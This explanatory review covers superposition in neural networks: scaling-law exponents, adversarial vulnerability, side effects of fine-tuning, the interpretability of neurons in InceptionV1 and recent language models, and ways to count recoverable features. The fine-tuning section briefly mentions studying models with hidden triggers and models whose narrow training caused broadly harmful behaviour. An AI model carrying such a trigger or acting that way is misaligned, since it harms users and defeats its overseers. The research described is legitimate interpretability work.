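A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size, and researchers have proposed several explanations for the exponent. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives one from superposition, through the interference between overlapping directions.

They trained a version of the 2022 toy model on up to 10,240 features that differ in how often they occur. They controlled superposition by changing the optimizer's weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the vectors that represent features, so the model keeps only the most frequent features. Reversing its sign pushes the vectors towards length 1, so the model represents nearly all the features.

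When the model drops rare features, its loss is proportional to their total frequency. As with the size of a dictionary, if the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/iᵅ, with α above 1, this loss falls as 1/m^(α − 1), where m is the number of features the model keeps.

When the model represents all the features, the loss comes mainly from the squared overlaps between their directions. The average squared overlap between random unit directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m. This second law barely depends on the feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues found it for frequencies that fell linearly, exponentially or as a power law. It breaks down if frequencies fall too steeply, so *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a result for sufficiently balanced frequencies.

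Liu and colleagues then fitted loss against width in four families of open language models and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. With that exponent, doubling the width reduces the width-dependent part of the loss to 53 percent of its previous value, compared with 50 percent for an exact 1/m law.

An exponent of 0.91 isn't enough to identify the regime, since a model that drops rare features would have the same exponent if α were 1.91. But word frequencies fall more slowly, with α close to 1. For α = 1 and 50,000 tokens, doubling the dimensions from 2,048 to 4,096 would reduce the loss from dropped tokens by only 22 percent. The fit is therefore evidence for strong superposition if tokens are the right features.

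That assumption limits the result to the head. Shi and colleagues note that the analysis sets the number of features to the vocabulary size and does not measure intermediate layers. They also note that the 1/m law assumes evenly spread directions, which simulations support but no one has proved for trained networks. Evenly spread directions are also weak evidence of a learned arrangement, because random directions are spread almost as evenly. For 50,000 unit directions in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest possible average squared overlap is 92 percent of the value for random directions.

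Width also rarely changes alone. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width. Sun and colleagues trained language models of 152 shapes, with between 0.3 and 50 million parameters, and estimated that the best depth grows as the parameter count to the power 0.46. The best width would then grow only as the parameter count to the power 0.27. In a family of models that follows these estimates, wider models are also much deeper, so a fit of loss against width includes some of the benefit of depth.

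### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Overlap between features could make such attacks easier, because an attacker can slightly activate many features whose interference shifts the same reading in the same direction.

In a toy model whose input is the list of feature values, the size of this effect follows from the Gram matrix. A perturbation of length η can change the reading of feature i by at most η times the length of row i. That length is 1 for perpendicular unit directions and √(d/m) for d unit directions that form a tight frame in m dimensions. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, an attacker could move a reading about 16 times as far in a tight frame as with perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues saw this kind of effect in 2022, when their toy model's vulnerability to attack more than tripled as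 superposition formed.

Stevinson and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, study a classifier that maps an input x to h = Ex in a narrow layer and scores class i by ⟨wᵢ, h⟩. Adding δ to the input changes the difference between the scores of classes a and b by

⟨Eᵀ(w_a − w_b), δ⟩.

For a δ of fixed length, this is largest when δ points along Eᵀ(w_a − w_b). In the trained classifiers, each class's input directions lined up with its readout direction, so the best attack also used the directions of other classes, in proportion to their overlap with w_a − w_b.

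Three experiments on artificial data support this account:

- Attacks found by following the gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction.
- Attacks on one model worked on another to the extent that their Gram matrices were similar. The success rate rose from 5 to 98 percent as correlations in the input pushed separately trained models towards the same arrangement.
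- When the layer had one dimension per class, the learned directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

The last result is the most striking, but widening the layer changes more than the overlap. No control experiment can remove all overlap while keeping the width fixed, because the class directions cannot all be perpendicular when there are more classes than dimensions. The formula also applies to perpendicular directions, so a large enough perturbation would still succeed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that overlap is enough to cause vulnerability in the settings they studied, but leave open whether it is necessary.

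For deeper networks, the evidence is indirect. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks matched interference in the classification head more closely as they narrowed the layer before it. They did not identify features in the intermediate layers. Shi and colleagues discuss two other studies, which had differing results. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks, lowered the number of features per dimension in toy models. Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated an effective number of features from SAE activations and found that it can rise as a network becomes more robust. Neither measure counts features that a readout can recover.

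### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of examples, can change behaviour that the examples don't cover. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) link such unintended effects to overlap between features. As with steering, strengthening one feature would also strengthen others with nearby directions.

Overlap between features could correlate with side effects even if a shortage of dimensions did not cause those effects. Related concepts often have similar directions, as the word clusters of Prieto and colleagues illustrate, and a model may generalise from one concept to another because they are related. A better test would compare pairs of features with the same overlap, some related in meaning and some not. If interference causes the side effects, they should be about equally large in both groups.

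Side effects could also arise without overlap. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models. The fine-tuned models included some with hidden triggers and some whose narrow training had caused broadly harmful behaviour. They found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. If a neuron contributes to several behaviours because they need the same function, strengthening that neuron changes them all.

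### The classic evidence from InceptionV1

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects an interpretation he helped establish. In 2019, he and Chris Olah studied a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later layers could read it back. The example became a standard illustration of superposition.

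The original interpretation required a later neuron to read that combination, but Cammarata now reports that none does. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

The last layer of InceptionV1 also seemed to be evidence of superposition, because researchers could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata attributes this to problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the retrained layer should have been hard to interpret too.

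He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller models had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger model had several for particular kinds of car, but they did not mix unrelated concepts. This counts against the simplest version of superposition, in which a network short of room combines features that rarely occur together. It better fits the toy models with correlated features, which can merge similar features into a common direction when room is short.

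These results concern how people interpret neurons, which is an unreliable guide to what a network stores. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who looked at the inputs that most strongly activated a neuron or a random direction. These inputs showed coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. The percentage of interpretable neurons therefore means little unless it is compared with the percentage for random directions. The car circuit is stronger evidence than the percentages because it concerns what later neurons use.

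### How many jobs a neuron has

Estimates of legibility have also changed greatly for language models. The OpenAI project that described GPT-2's neurons in 2023 had a success rate of 1.7 percent. Neurons in models like Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can have positive or negative activations, and each sign is called a "pole." In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

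The 2023 test checked whether a description accounted for more than half of a neuron's variance, whereas the 2026 audits check whether its activations have a common purpose. Cammarata warns that his figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new functions from its original one during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

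*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists five criteria researchers use to decide whether a neuron has a single meaning. Depending on the criterion, the neuron must respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist division into smaller parts. A neuron can meet one criterion and fail another, so percentages of single-meaning neurons based on different criteria can differ without either being wrong.

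Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgments of meaning. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every forward pass, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

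They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested how well other models could use them. Given a description, a judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. The predicted values undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

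Random text is an easy comparison for a detector. If the 5 percent error rate were the same for both kinds of passage, a detector for a neuron active in one passage in a thousand would produce about 50 false alarms for every correct detection. The replacement test is more convincing because it measures the effect on the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues also ran baselines with random directions and acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

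The sparsity result comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each, the group found the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number of neurons needed per token still rose, as it did in all four families of ordinary models without experts:

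| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The Goodfire figure also leaves out a shared expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, although 12 percent would have been enough if they had been ranked differently. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert.

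Sparse activity is weak evidence that a network is in superposition. A network can recover overlapping features only if its activity is sparse, but a network with one neuron per concept would also have few neurons active at a time.

### What a neuron writes

A neuron's effect on the rest of a transformer is simpler than its response to inputs, because the neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore examined neurons' output vectors as well as what activates them. They interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

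One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. In both cases, it adds "John" to the output. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by the inputs that activate it, and its automated description does not mention the shared name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

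This is evidence that language models don't compute most of their features the way some small networks do. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, and in the dense circuit that Newgas found, each neuron helped compute many unrelated features. If a language model computed most of its features in either way, far more than 1 percent of its neurons should write unrelated concepts. Neurons could still make small contributions to many other features, which would be hard to notice beside their main effects.

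Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. This suggests how a model could know more facts than it has neurons without packing unrelated facts together. Each fact could use a combination of general-purpose neurons, just as the two facts about someone named John share a neuron.

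### The residual stream and the MLP neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, draws the line between the two parts of a transformer. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, and gives four reasons:

1. Superposition in both places would cause too much interference.
2. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
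3. Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it gained.
4. VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into parts, finds fewer working parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

Her claim concerns well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with room to spare doesn't need compression anywhere.

The first three reasons fit the theory of computation in superposition, where known constructions need sparse inputs and, in deep networks, extra layers for correction. But these reasons only identify drawbacks, and training could still find a solution whose benefits outweigh them. The fourth is a measurement that depends on the method finding every part. If the method missed many rarely used parts, or merged several into one, the true number of parts could exceed the number of neurons.

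Legible neurons are compatible with superposition in the residual stream, and may even imply that directions there overlap. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model correspond to about 1.3 million neurons, all writing to a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions. Even a single MLP block usually has several times more neurons than the stream has dimensions. If most neurons each wrote a different concept, the concepts' directions would have to overlap.

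The concepts that neurons write may not all be different. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers, so neurons in different layers could write the same concept repeatedly. Overlap also meets only the first condition in the definition of superposition. Later layers must be able to recover each concept individually, which cannot be inferred from the number of neurons.

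If one component writes to the residual stream along wᵢ and a later one reads from it along vⱼ, the inner product ⟨vⱼ, wᵢ⟩ acts as a weight between them, called a virtual weight. When there are more features than dimensions, many of these weights must be nonzero, even between unrelated features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

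Earlier work at Anthropic found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku join features that were never active together in millions of tokens. The researchers suspected interference but had no further evidence. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer transformer small enough to analyse weight by weight. They scored each weight by how strongly it affects the output and by whether that effect helps or harms the model's predictions. They needed the second score because two features might have an unused connection for reasons unrelated to a shortage of dimensions. For example, there may have been no pressure during training to remove it.

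Researchers have also found sharing among neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) fitted classifiers that could each use only a few neurons, and reported clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models. These examples show that both occur, but not how common they are. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network is in superposition either, because rotated axes and accidental collisions during training can produce them even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Shi and colleagues note that no one has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

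### Neurons as practical tools

Neurons may be useful units for some purposes, whether or not they share concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons were as sparse as SAE latents, and used them to trace how a model produces an output. In open models, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons as detectors of harmful text without labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

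### Counting recoverable features

A direct test would count the features. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree of a layer as

(the largest number of features in superposition that one readout can recover) / m.

The packing degree is defined for a stated list of features, a type of readout, and a required accuracy. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions. For two rare features in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU readout. With a linear readout, it is 0 if the required R² is above 1/2, because neither feature can be recovered that accurately.

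Shi and colleagues found no reported packing degree for a trained network, but the results of Prieto and colleagues allow a rough calculation for one of their small autoencoders. With a width of 800 and a required R² of 0.5, it held 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. Dividing by the width gives a packing degree of about 0.65 with a linear readout, which counts only the first group, and about 5.7 with a nonlinear readout, which counts both.

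For a language model, researchers would first need a list of several thousand properties that they can label automatically. One possibility is whether each of 20,000 words has occurred in the last 50 tokens. They would fit one readout to the activation vectors of a layer, measure R² for every property on new text, and estimate the directions to check that they overlap. The result would depend on several choices:

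- **The list.** SAE latents would make the test circular. The encoder calculates every latent from the activation vector, so recovery is perfect by construction, even for a random dictionary.
- **The readout.** A large nonlinear network could calculate new properties from the stored ones and count them as well. A single linear map followed by a cut-off leaves less room for this.
- **The required accuracy.** For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the R² values of a linear readout add up to at most m. As many as 2m features could therefore reach an R² of 0.5, but only about 1.1m could reach 0.9.
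- **Correlations.** Twelve months on a circle can have a packing degree of 6 with a linear readout, although their values contain only two independent numbers. The count should therefore come with the number of principal components that the listed features need.

As with classifiers for ANDs, researchers would need to compare the trained model with an untrained copy, and to change recovered values in the trained model to test whether later layers use them. A packing degree well above 1 for a varied list would establish superposition in that layer, but a low value might only mean that the list left out most of what the layer represents.

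Researchers could use the same list to test Linsefors's distinction. Suppose a readout recovers 10,000 overlapping features from a residual stream of width 4,096, and the same 10,000 from an MLP block with 16,384 neurons. The packing degree would be 2.4 in the stream and 0.6 in the block. To show that the block also holds more features than it has neurons, researchers would need a longer list and would have to recover at least 16,385 features from the block.
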